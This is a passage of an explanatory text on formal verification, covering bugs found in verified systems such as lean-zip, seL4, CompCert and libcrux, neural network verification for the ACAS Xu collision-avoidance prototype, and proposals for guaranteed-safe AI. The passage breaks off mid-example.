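The first property holds in both columns because Alice encrypts N₁ for Bob, who sends it back only in his answer to her, so nobody else can produce that answer. The second holds because N₂ can't get back to Bob unless Alice has decrypted his message and replied to someone. In Lowe's attack, she replies to Mallory. The third holds among honest participants because they never reveal N₁ to an outsider, so no outsider can pass it to Bob in Alice's name. In Lowe's attack, Alice herself sends N₁ to Mallory, who then passes it to Bob in her name.

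In the bottom row, only the assumption changes, and the verdict changes with it. The verdict also changes between the second and third properties in the right-hand column, where the assumption stays the same. The verdict on this protocol therefore depends as much on the assumptions as on the specification, and the change of assumption alone is enough to explain Lowe's attack. Anyone who accepts the conditions stated for a cell but disagrees with its entry has made a mistake.

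Which column describes a real network depends on who will hold keys. A small laboratory might reasonably assume that all its users are honest, but a bank that issues a key to everyone who opens an account can't. The second property is also too weak for the bank, which needs to know that Alice meant to deal with it, not merely that she was online.

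## Bugs found in formally verified software

Lowe's attack on the Needham-Schroeder protocol did not depend on a false step in the BAN derivation. Similarly, when people test verified software, they find bugs, some of them serious, but nearly always in something the proof assumed or did not cover. The bugs' locations therefore show what a real product's trusted base contains and which parts of the product the proof protected.

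### lean-zip

A great deal of software uses zlib, a C library for compressing data. Ten AI agents rewrote it in Lean, under the name lean-zip, and proved theorems about the result. Slides from Lean (2026), the project that develops the language, claim that the AI "proved the code correct". In April 2026 a programmer set out to break it, and kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the attempt. One of the main theorems, in ordinary notation, is

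decompress(compress(d, l)) = d

for every compression level l and every sequence of bytes d shorter than one gigabyte. The slides, from June, give a later version in which the caller sets a maximum output size and d may have any length up to it.

The theorem alone would also hold for two functions that return their input unchanged. This is not a practical worry, because lean-zip has further proofs about parts of the compression format and passes zlib's test suite. More importantly, the theorem covers only data that lean-zip's own compressor produced. People also decompress files from strangers, and the theorem doesn't cover malicious files.

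The tester concentrated on files of that kind and had an AI agent, a version of Claude, fuzz the code, which means running it on huge numbers of random or deliberately malformed inputs and watching for crashes. The tester first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 runs, together with tools that detect illegal memory access. It also wrote 48 files modelled on known vulnerabilities in zlib. It found no memory errors in the compiled Lean code and two bugs elsewhere.

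One bug was in the part that reads zip archives. That code requests as much memory as the archive's stated content size, without checking that size against the actual file, so a false size can make the program run out of memory and stop. lean-zip has no theorems about this part. Even a careful tester can call a whole program verified when the theorems cover only some of it. The post first describes the code under test, including the archive reader, as "purely the verified code" and mentions only later that nobody had verified the reader.

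The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, and it affected every version of Lean 4 up to then. When a program allocates an array, the runtime adds 24 bytes to the requested size for its own records. If the requested size is close to the largest number the machine can store, the sum wraps around, as in the merge sort example, and the runtime reserves only a few bytes for an enormous array. The program can then write outside that memory. In Lean's logic an array is a mathematical object that takes up no memory, so theorems about lean-zip's functions could not have exposed the bug.

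Neither bug contradicts any theorem, although the post's title suggests that a proof was wrong. The tools found no crashes or memory errors in the proved code, but Lean's design prevents most memory errors in any program written in it, whether or not anyone proves theorems about the program. The 105 million runs are therefore good evidence for the language but little evidence for the theorem.

### Three distributed systems

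*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) is the most thorough search for bugs of this kind. It examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, research prototypes that keep copies of the same data on several servers and must keep those copies consistent even when machines crash or messages are lost. The researchers read the code and specifications and ran the systems with a tool that simulated network and disk faults. They found 16 bugs and reported them to the developers.

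| Place | Bugs | An assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code for messages | 5 | Every message arrives exactly once |
| Unproved code for saving to disk and recovering | 3 | A write to disk either finishes or has no effect |
| Limits on memory and message size | 3 | A message can be as long as necessary |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the tool reports no error, the proof succeeded |
| Specifications | 2 | An assertion in a client program tests for the right thing |

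The eleven bugs in the first three rows were in the code that connects the proved part to the operating system, which Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer. Nine of them made servers crash or hang. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which may lose or repeat packets. If the network repeated an old update, the server applied it again and could overwrite newer data. Such a run was outside A, in the notation used above, so the proof did not apply to it.

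One of the eleven bugs comes close to being a bug in proved code. Verdi's developers proved their program in the proof assistant Coq and used Coq to translate it into the language OCaml. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function in the translated code ran out of memory and crashed the server trying to help it catch up. Like the sorting specification, the proof did not cover memory use.

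Each specification bug would have let a faulty program pass verification, though neither made the existing servers return wrong results. For IronFleet, the researchers changed seven lines to disable the code that recognises repeated requests, and the altered server still passed verification. If a client then resent "add one" because the first reply was lost, the server could add one twice. The developers replied that they had known about this and that their definition of consistency did not require each request to take effect exactly once, and they added a comment to the source code to make that clear. The two sides agreed on what the proof established but not on what users would expect, and no further proof could have settled that. The other bug was an assertion in a Chapar client that repeated the condition of the "if" statement around it, so it was always true and checked nothing.

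### Bugs in the checker

The tool bugs are alarming because they can make the tools report a program as verified when it isn't. IronFleet's build program read only the first message in the verifier's output, so it missed a second message reporting that the prover had crashed. The prover supplied with IronFleet could not start because the package contained libraries for the wrong kind of processor. With both faults present, the build program would report any program as verified, including one that asserted something false. Fonseca and colleagues found the critical faults in the code around the parts of the tools that reason about proofs, and found none in those parts themselves. Faults in the surrounding code are easier to fix but can equally produce a false report of verification.

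Proof assistants can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 marking a short, bogus proof of that theorem as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to that one, and the developers fixed it in the first release candidate for 4.34.0. Trail of Bits exploited the bug on purpose, which is much less likely to happen by accident. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) argues that people are unlikely to hit a checker bug by chance, notice nothing wrong, and end up believing a false theorem. This argument is convincing for people who understand their own proofs, but less so for a program that tries thousands of proofs and keeps whatever the checker accepts.

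### Comparing verified systems with their rivals

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the three systems and searched specifically for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the servers reach agreement. Protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and they were the part covered by the proofs. The researchers found no protocol errors. They then sampled a year of confirmed bug reports for four widely used unverified systems (LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra) and classified 555 of them. Twelve were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system.

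The researchers' explanation is that a bug in proved code can survive only if the specification or the verifier has a fault that hides exactly that bug. That takes two matching mistakes, whereas one is enough in ordinary code. They don't compare the total numbers of bugs, because the unverified systems have many more features, users and developers, and because they searched the two groups by different methods. The twelve protocol bugs are only about 2% of the 555 bugs in the unverified systems. Most of the others were in storage (230) and management tools (160), which nobody had verified in any of the three prototypes. So the proofs seem to have eliminated a dangerous but relatively rare kind of bug.

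CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the program it produces behaves as the source code prescribes. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues used Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, to test eleven compilers, including CompCert. According to Fonseca and colleagues, Yang's team found more than 325 bugs, of which 11 were in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in its unproved parts, such as the front end that reads the source code. The proved optimisation steps had none, according to kirancodes.me.

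The 2022 paper on CompCert's trusted base reports that, after another decade of use, there were still no known problems in the verified parts. Of the known problems, two were rare cases in the front end, a few were subtle errors about the meaning of instructions, and most were in the last stage, which prints the assembly code. The paper also puts CompCert's number of bugs "many orders of magnitude below usual compilers". The gap in the 2011 totals is much smaller, with 11 bugs in CompCert and an average of just over 31 in each of the other ten compilers. Such totals depend heavily on how long people look for bugs and where. The lack of known bugs in the verified parts is better evidence, because the testers had ample opportunity to find them.

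### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4 is the operating system kernel whose remaining tests Paulson asked about, and its team publishes the assumptions of its proofs. (The kernel of an operating system is its innermost part, which controls memory and keeps programs apart, and has nothing to do with the kernel of a proof assistant.) The abstract of the original paper, *seL4*, already names four things that the team assumed to be correct: the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* goes into much more detail:

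- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors are correct. They handle entry to and exit from the kernel and direct access to hardware.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code have loaded the kernel properly and put it into a consistent starting state.
- The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and the kernel manages its caches correctly.
- No device that can write directly to memory misbehaves. A network card with a faulty driver could otherwise overwrite the kernel.
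- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the model includes every channel through which they could.

The team knows that the last assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing. A program may be able to infer a secret from how long an operation takes. The confidentiality proof is still valid, but its conclusion holds only for the channels in the model. In the same list, the team also acknowledges a gap in its treatment of virtual memory, the mechanism that separates programs from one another. The team proved a set of conditions under which the kernel's own use of memory is safe, but no machine has checked that the set is complete, and readers "have to trust us" on that point.

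On some processor types, the team no longer has to assume that the compiler is correct, because an automatic tool proves that the compiled kernel matches the C code, as long as the user compiles it with the right settings. The team also relies on the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and on the consistency of its logic, but considers a fault in either far less likely than a false assumption about hardware or boot code.

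These assumptions apply to the versions of seL4 that have proofs, and some versions have none. *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, a set of slides by Andronick of the seL4 team, rejects several tempting inferences, including that anyone who downloads seL4 gets a verified kernel and that a system built on a verified kernel is itself verified. The forum answer *Which code is verified?* explains how to check exactly which code the proof covers in a particular configuration, something very few products allow. The build combines all the C code into one file, and everything in that file either has a proof, has an explicit assumption about it, or never runs as part of the kernel.

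### Cedar and the gap between model and code

The seL4 team proved properties of the C code that people compile. Amazon took a different approach with Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what in an application, such as that members of the finance team may read invoices. Its engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved properties of the model, such as that it refuses a request whenever a rule that forbids the request applies. Customers run a separate program, which the engineers wrote in Rust. To check that the two agree, the engineers generate large numbers of random rules and requests, give them to both the model and the Rust program, and compare the answers. Any difference means that at least one of the two is wrong.

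The theorem is about M, the Lean program, and the evidence that the Rust program behaves like M comes from testing. If the two programs disagree on a fraction p of the random inputs, the chance that N independent tests all miss the disagreement is (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly e⁻ᵖᴺ. A million tests would almost certainly find a disagreement on one input in ten thousand, but would almost certainly miss a disagreement on one in ten billion. This calculation applies only to random inputs, and attackers don't choose theirs at random.

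Amazon has proved properties of Cedar's Lean model and tested the production code against that model. This lets engineers make the production code fast and change it without redoing the proofs, and the model is easier to read than the production code. The tests are demanding because they compare the code's complete answer with the model's each time, instead of only checking for crashes. Whether testing is enough without a proof about the production code depends on how the code is used.

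Microsoft used a related method for its Confidential Consortium Framework, a system for running services across several servers without having to trust the servers' operators. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) describes how the team wrote a formal specification of how the servers agree, then checked records of real runs against it. This suits distributed systems, where the same input can lead to many acceptable runs depending on timing, so there is no single right answer to compare with. The team found serious bugs in the agreement protocol, including some that could have produced wrong results and others that could have stopped the system from making progress. The system was already in use, but the team fixed all the bugs before any user reported one.

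### The dispute over libcrux

In February 2026 a quarrel broke out over libcrux, a library of cryptographic code in Rust from the company Cryspen. Parts of libcrux have proofs in F*, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and the messaging app Signal uses some of its code. Nadim Kobeissi of the firm Symbolic Software reported vulnerabilities in libcrux and in a companion library, hpke-rs, and accused the developers of overselling their proofs. In its latest revision, from June, Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, counts thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. (The paper refers to CE Labs, which, as Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026) explains, Cryspen spun off that month.)

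The nine bugs in unverified code resemble Fonseca's shim bugs. One involved the order in which different processors store bytes and caused real decryption failures in Signal's protocol. Another was an integer overflow that made the program reuse a number it must use only once.

A week after the first report, Cryspen's chief scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He admitted that he had introduced the fault behind the decryption failures, in code that never ran on the machines he tested. But he maintained that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" and pointed to the record of HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. Its 245,000 lines of F* produce about 135,000 lines of C and assembly, and another 1,800 lines of unproved C connect these to particular platforms. In nine years, the developers twice found an error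 in a specification. More often, users found bugs in the connecting code, which makes up little more than 1% of the total. This is the developers' own account, but it fits what outsiders found in CompCert and the distributed systems.

Symbolic Software (2026) had already objected to this defence, arguing that the location of a bug matters for the developers' marketing but not to anyone whose system produced corrupted results. That is fair from a user's point of view, but the location matters a great deal to someone deciding whether proofs are worth the effort.

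Later the same day, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) addressed the claim about verified code and listed three faults. The first is in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. ML-KEM shortens some numbers to d bits and later expands them. To expand y, it computes 3,329 · y / 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programs usually round by adding half the divisor, here 2ᵈ⁻¹, before dividing and dropping the remainder. The specification instead added 1,664, the correct amount for the shortening step, where the divisor is 3,329. With d = 1, zero therefore expands to 832 instead of zero.

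The second fault was a missing step in the specification of encryption. The Rust code was right in the first two cases, as was an English comment beside the encryption code. The third fault was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers (0 to 4,095) all fit into a single bit. A developer had apparently copied it from the one-bit case and forgotten to change the bound.

Kobeissi's claim that the wrong rounding constant disagrees with the standard on every input holds for only four of the five sizes he lists. For d = 11, the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including zero. He is also mistaken in writing that a finished proof would have shown the code to be correct against the wrong definition. No correct proof could have shown this, because the code follows the standard and the specification doesn't. Anyone who had tried to complete the proof would have failed and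 might have discovered why.

Nobody discovered it because the verifier never checked those proofs. F* lets developers "admit" a statement, or accept it without proof, and libcrux's build files admitted whole modules. They admitted one group of slow modules by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated job that ever switched the checking on, although Bhargavan had written that every change to the repository must pass verification again before the developers accept it. The documentation still listed the affected modules as verified for correctness.

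The three faults don't contradict Bhargavan's sentence about verified code if "verified code" means running code with a checked proof, since none of them made a program return a wrong result. But on that reading, some code that the documentation called verified was not. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) describes two places where running code departs from a digital signature standard, both in parts that Kobeissi's paper counts as unverified. It also describes a wrong specification of multiplication that makes some axioms false. Proofs about the fast version for Intel processors rely on those axioms, and a theorem that depends on a false axiom may be false.

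Symbolic Software also says that the developers blocked its account and rejected its fixes, then adopted them. In their security advisory, as reproduced by GCVE (2026), the developers credit Kobeissi with first reporting two of the problems. Symbolic Software sells audits and has since released a competitor to hpke-rs, so it is not a neutral party, but anyone can check the faults in the public code. In his paper, Kobeissi finds the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but he does not conclude that verification is useless. He traces the difference between the two projects to how each documents its proofs, runs them automatically and describes their scope, all of which take less work than the proofs themselves.

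In April, Kobeissi's *Verification Facade* (2026) examined hax, the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code into F* for the proofs. Kobeissi wrote example programs whose translations differ from the originals in ways that matter for security. They show that someone could hide a flaw behind a valid proof, but he constructed them to show this, so they are not evidence that libcrux contains such flaws.

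*Verifying Verified Code* (2021) examined a C library from Amazon whose specifications are written as C programs, and found errors in those specifications that had survived code review, some for years. In one type of error, the program could never reach the line meant to check the property, so the check could not fail. In response, Amazon audited that library and related ones and found many similar problems.

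### Bugs found while proving

A count of the bugs that remain after verification omits those fixed along the way. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) reports that its developers found 160 bugs in that code, 16 by testing and 144 while working on the proof. The proof work alone found about one bug for every 60 lines, even though skilled people had written the code for a proof. Longer testing beforehand would have changed the split, so these figures don't measure how good proof is compared with testing.

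Proofs about Rust's standard library, which nearly every Rust program uses, found far fewer bugs. According to *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026), the effort had uncovered no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities by June 2026. It did find wrong results from some low-level shift instructions, missing safety labels, and comments that misstated what a caller must guarantee. The paper treats the lack of vulnerabilities as evidence that the existing tests are good, which seems right for code that so many people have used and examined. Each proof also shows that the errors it checks for can't occur in that function, within the proof's scope.

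## Collision-avoidance neural networks: verified properties and an unsafe system

People can read the source code of a compiler or an operating system and work out what each line is for. Nobody can do this with a neural network, because its behaviour depends on thousands to billions of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. But a network with fixed weights is a mathematical function, so people can prove statements about it. Since 2017, researchers have practised such proofs on a set of small networks designed to keep drones from colliding with other aircraft. They have proved several properties, but two of the researchers have also shown that the same networks can steer a drone into a collision.

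### The ACAS Xu prototype

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers worked out in advance which manoeuvre was best in each situation and stored the answers in a table of more than two gigabytes. That is a lot of memory for certified aircraft computers, so researchers built a prototype that replaces the table with neural networks and needs less than three megabytes.

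The prototype has seven inputs, which describe the drone and an approaching aircraft, the intruder:

- ρ, the distance between them in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder, measured in radians from the drone's heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the drone's, also in radians
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the drone and the intruder in feet per second
- τ, the number of seconds until the two lose their vertical separation
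- the previous advisory

The output is a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn is necessary), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees a second and a strong one is 3. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five inputs and computes the scores using 300 internal nodes in six layers.

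### Two of the ten properties

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote down ten properties that they expected these networks to have, and built a solver to check them. Write s(COC) for the score of "clear of conflict". Their third property is

φ₃: if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then s(COC) > the lowest of the five scores

In words, if a fast intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network calls for a turn. The second property is

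φ₂: if ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1145 and v_int ≤ 60, then s(COC) < the highest of the five scores

In words, if the intruder is far away and much slower than the drone, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option.

The solver proved φ₃ for all 42 networks tested. It found counterexamples to φ₂ in 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, so after a turn they may favour another turn even when the intruder is far away. Property φ₈ also failed. It says that after a "weak left", with plenty of vertical separation, the network should either continue with "weak left" or give the all-clear. The counterexample showed a real disagreement with the original table, and the team planned to retrain the network. In both cases the solver found an input that violates the property, and people then decided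 that φ₂ was a poor specification and that φ₈ had exposed a faulty network.

Six of the other seven properties held in every case the solver finished. For one of these, φ₁, the solver ran out of time on four of the 45 networks. It also ran out of time on the remaining property, φ₇, which concerned a single network.

### How the solver proves a property

To prove φ₃, Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input that meets the conditions but gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. If it shows that none exists, the property holds.

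Each internal node computes a weighted sum z of values from the previous layer and passes on max(0, z), a function called ReLU. Without ReLU, the whole problem would consist of linear equations and inequalities, for which a standard algorithm, the simplex method, either finds a solution or shows that none exists. ReLU isn't linear, but it has two linear cases. The node passes on z unchanged if z is at least zero, and passes on zero if z is at most zero.

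Suppose a toy network computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and the property to prove is that its output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. A counterexample would be an x in that range that gives an output above 1. If x is at least zero, the output is x, so x would have to be above 1, which is outside the range. If x is at most zero, the output is −x, so x would have to be below −1, which is also outside the range. These two cases cover every x, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

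Three hundred nodes allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids nearly all of them. It lets nodes violate the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a node into its two cases only after five repairs. It also keeps narrowing each node's range of possible values. When a range no longer includes both positive and negative values, only one case remains for that node. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the nodes often settled all the others. For φ₃, the solver averaged about 1,240 splits and eleven minutes per network. The problem is NP-complete, though, so no known method is fast on every network.

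### Following the whole flight

The ten properties concern what a network outputs for a single set of inputs. The system is meant to prevent collisions, and whether it does also depends on how the aircraft move and what the networks advise each second afterward. Katz and colleagues knew this and suggested that later work might check whether following the advice avoids collisions.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, combined the networks with equations of motion for both aircraft, and counted a flight as unsafe if the two came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. Their assumptions favoured the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows every advisory exactly and immediately. Every flight starts with the intruder outside the system's range of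 60,760 feet, about ten nautical miles.

The researchers worked backwards from the unsafe states, which they divided into about 1.27 million small regions. For each region, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and kept only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the advice that leads to the unsafe region. They repeated this step until no states remained or the intruder was out of range. To make this manageable, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before feeding them to the networks. Whenever they found an unsafe flight in this rounded version, they replayed it in the original system.

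Finding a flight that was unsafe in both usually took less than a minute. In one, a slow drone turns as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but the turn is too late. A longer range might fix that. In a more worrying case, the intruder approaches from behind and the drone is already moving out of its path, but the system causes a collision by turning the drone back.

Unsafe flights are rare, which makes them hard to find by simulation. In runs of 1.5 million random encounters, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 unsafe flights per run when the two aircraft stayed at the same altitude. When the aircraft began at different altitudes, they found about one unsafe flight in every fourteen runs.

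The analysis also showed that no unsafe flight exists in the rounded version if the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second. This result doesn't cover the original system, and the analysis checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet a second cross the danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. The collisions found in the analysis have neither limitation, because each is a specific flight that anyone can replay in the original system.

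### Why both results stand

Let X be the set of inputs that meet the conditions of φ₃, and U the set of unsafe states. The two specifications are:

- One output: for every x in X, s(COC) at x is above the lowest score at x.
- Whole flight: for every flight s₁, s₂, …, sₙ that starts out of range, no sᵢ is in U.

| | One output (φ₃) | Whole flight |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One network, run once | All 45 networks, run once a second, with the motion of both aircraft |
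| Assumptions | The input is in X | The intruder starts out of range and flies straight; sensors and manoeuvres are perfect |
| Specification | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score | The aircraft never come within 500 feet without vertical separation |
| Verdict | Holds for the 42 networks tested | Fails |

The verdicts do not conflict because neither specification implies the other. φ₃ applies only when the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at about 1,940 feet a second or more, so they meet within a second. Even a strong turn moves the drone sideways by less than 25 feet in that time. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they will therefore come within 500 feet of each other, even with advice that satisfies φ₃. Conversely, a system that kept aircraft safely apart would never reach this situation at equal altitude, so its advice there would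 not matter.

φ₃ is still a reasonable check that a network behaves consistently in a region where everyone agrees on the right answer. Somebody who hears only that the networks are "verified", however, will probably assume that someone has proved the second specification.

### Local robustness

For networks that classify images, it is hard even to write down properties like φ₃, because nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a cat. Researchers therefore usually prove a property that needs no such formula. A network is locally robust at an input x, within a distance ε, if

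for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, class(x′) = class(x)

The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any single number of the input. For a picture, the formula means that the class stays the same as long as no pixel value changes by more than ε. This matters because attackers can often make a network misclassify a picture with changes too small for people to see. Katz and colleagues tested the same property on one of the ACAS Xu networks. At two of five test points, they found an input within a distance of 0.05 that produced a different advisory, and proved that there was no such input within 0.025.

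A network can satisfy the formula and still give the wrong class. One that calls every picture a cat is robust everywhere, just as a program that always returns the empty list meets the requirement that its output be sorted. The formula also covers only inputs within ε of a single input x. A picture that has been slightly rotated or taken in fog usually falls outside that range, and a proof for a thousand test pictures does not extend to the next picture from the camera. Robustness at every input would be undesirable, because somewhere between the situations that call for a left turn and those that call for a right turn, a small change in the input should change the advice.

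### Rounding errors

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Two programs that run the same network but add the numbers in a different order can therefore produce slightly different outputs.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these differences to construct an attack. They took pictures for which the verifier MIPVerify had certified a network as robust, and dimmed each picture until the network only just passed verification. They then used the verifier to find the altered picture within the permitted distance that came closest to changing the class. Finally, they made random changes of less than a millionth to that picture until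 the running network misclassified it.

They tried the attack on 32 pictures of handwritten digits and 32 small colour photographs, running the network in five standard ways on each image. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. It worked on 25 of the 32 photographs with the method that rounds most heavily, which is also particularly fast, and on six with the least vulnerable method. The verifier had declared the network robust in all these cases.

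This is the same kind of gap as the overflow in merge sort, except that here the checker's arithmetic is also inexact. MIPVerify's solver rounds, so MIPVerify had not strictly proved robustness even for real numbers. Reluplex has the same weakness. It measures its accumulated error at regular intervals and corrects it if necessary, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee correct answers.

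Because Jia and Rinard had to prepare the pictures so carefully, their result is weak evidence of how often such failures happen by accident. The result matters more when an attacker chooses the inputs, or even supplies the network. They also tested CROWN, a verifier that uses cautious approximations. It accepted none of the dimmed digits, which suggests that the approximations leave a useful margin. But they then built a network to deceive CROWN, and CROWN wrongly declared that network robust.

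Verifying a slightly larger ε than necessary provides no guarantee against rounding error, since nobody knows how large that error can get. A verifier can account for rounding exactly if it is given the details of how the network will run, but the proof then applies only to that way of running it. Designers can also restrict a network to coarse steps, so that rounding to the nearest step removes the errors.

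### Network verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Verifiers have improved a great deal since Reluplex. They compete every year on a shared set of problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the next edition, which had thirteen tools and 3,618 problems. The problems still include the ACAS Xu properties, but each ACAS Xu network has only about 13,000 parameters (weights and similar numbers), while the largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million.

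A network's architecture, as well as its size, can make it hard to verify. The competition includes two vision transformers, which use the same type of architecture as today's language models. Their designers had to cut them down to two or three layers so that verifiers might handle them. The networks classify only about 60% of their test pictures correctly, and the property to prove is robustness when each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 of its range. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

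The organisers also changed a rule because of rounding. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance. This effectively changed the specification, so one tool could prove a property while another submitted a counterexample, and both could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample had to meet the input conditions exactly, and the organisers ran the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output missed its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the organisers did not use the result against tools that had claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases still depend on how one runs the network.

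Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but the competition has no comparable check for an answer that a property holds. Such an answer loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, sometimes reports that a property holds only because a hard search found no violations, and its developer calls these answers unsound. Bak and a colleague created the second-placed tool, vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Its high place is good evidence that it works, especially as a wrong answer loses fifteen times as many points as a right one earns, but anyone who relies on its answers still has to trust its code.

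Some newer problems get closer to the behaviour of a whole system. One concerns a controller for a small drone and uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of the drone. If every step from a given region lowers that number, then under suitable conditions the drone settles into the intended state. A verifier can therefore prove something about the whole flight by checking single steps, which φ₃ doesn't allow. But the result depends on the model of the drone's motion, which in this problem is itself a small neural network that approximates the real equations.

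### Guarantees for advanced AI

Some researchers want guarantees of this kind for much more capable systems. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that above certain levels of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that their AI systems are safe. Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. They want the guarantees to be quantitative, for example

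P(the run is not in S) ≤ p

where the world model determines the probability and p is a small number such as one in a million.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how to write the first two parts, the definition of harm and the model of the world, for more general AI systems. Harm is easy to define for ACAS Xu, since hardly anyone would dispute that 500 feet is too close, and well-known equations describe how aircraft move. Even so, Bak and Tran had to assume perfect sensors and an intruder aircraft that never turns. An AI system that advises patients or runs a business can harm people in ways that nobody has listed, often through the reactions of other people, which no comparable equations describe.

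The proposal doesn't require a general formula for harm, because a specification can rule out particular outcomes for a particular system. The world model can include uncertainty, so it needn't predict exactly what will happen. The guarantee is explicitly relative to that model, which people can test and improve as they do in other sciences. These replies are convincing for a system with a narrow task, but weaker for a general-purpose assistant, because somebody must still list the unacceptable outcomes, and a proof will not reveal one that is missing.

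Earlier simulations had put the risk of a near-collision for aircraft using the ACAS Xu networks at about one in 10,000. Evaluators commonly compare the number of near-collisions with and without such a system, but Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this comparison and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

The British research agency ARIA has been trying to put the proposal into practice. Dalrymple was the first director of its programme, which had a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The plan included a common language for world models and specifications, and funding for a dedicated machine learning team. Six teams studied how specifications could reflect society's values. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it had dropped the plan for a machine learning team because it now expected leading AI models to acquire many of the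 necessary abilities anyway.

Nora Ammann has since taken over as director and written a new version of the programme's thesis. The goal is still to provide quantitative guarantees for AI-produced code, control systems and models, and possible applications include electricity grids and clinical trials. But since May 2026, ARIA has concentrated on tools for this work and on cybersecurity. It is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use, including code on millions of Android devices. These projects are more likely to succeed because a program can be modelled much more accurately than a patient or an economy. For the same reason, their success would not answer the objection about harm in the physical world.

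## Code that AI systems write and prove correct

AI agents already write some programs, such as lean-zip, together with proofs of their correctness, and since 2025 several teams have measured how well agents do this. When a checker accepts an agent's proof, the code nearly always meets the specification. Errors in the specification itself are much more common, whether an agent or a person wrote it.

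### From a request to a proof

Somebody turns a request in ordinary language into a formal specification, writes code, and proves that the code meets the specification. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) calls the last two steps "vericoding" when a language model does them. The name contrasts with "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want and accept whatever code a model returns.

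Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, give an example from matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts:

1. A user reports that one style of histogram does not fit inside its axes.
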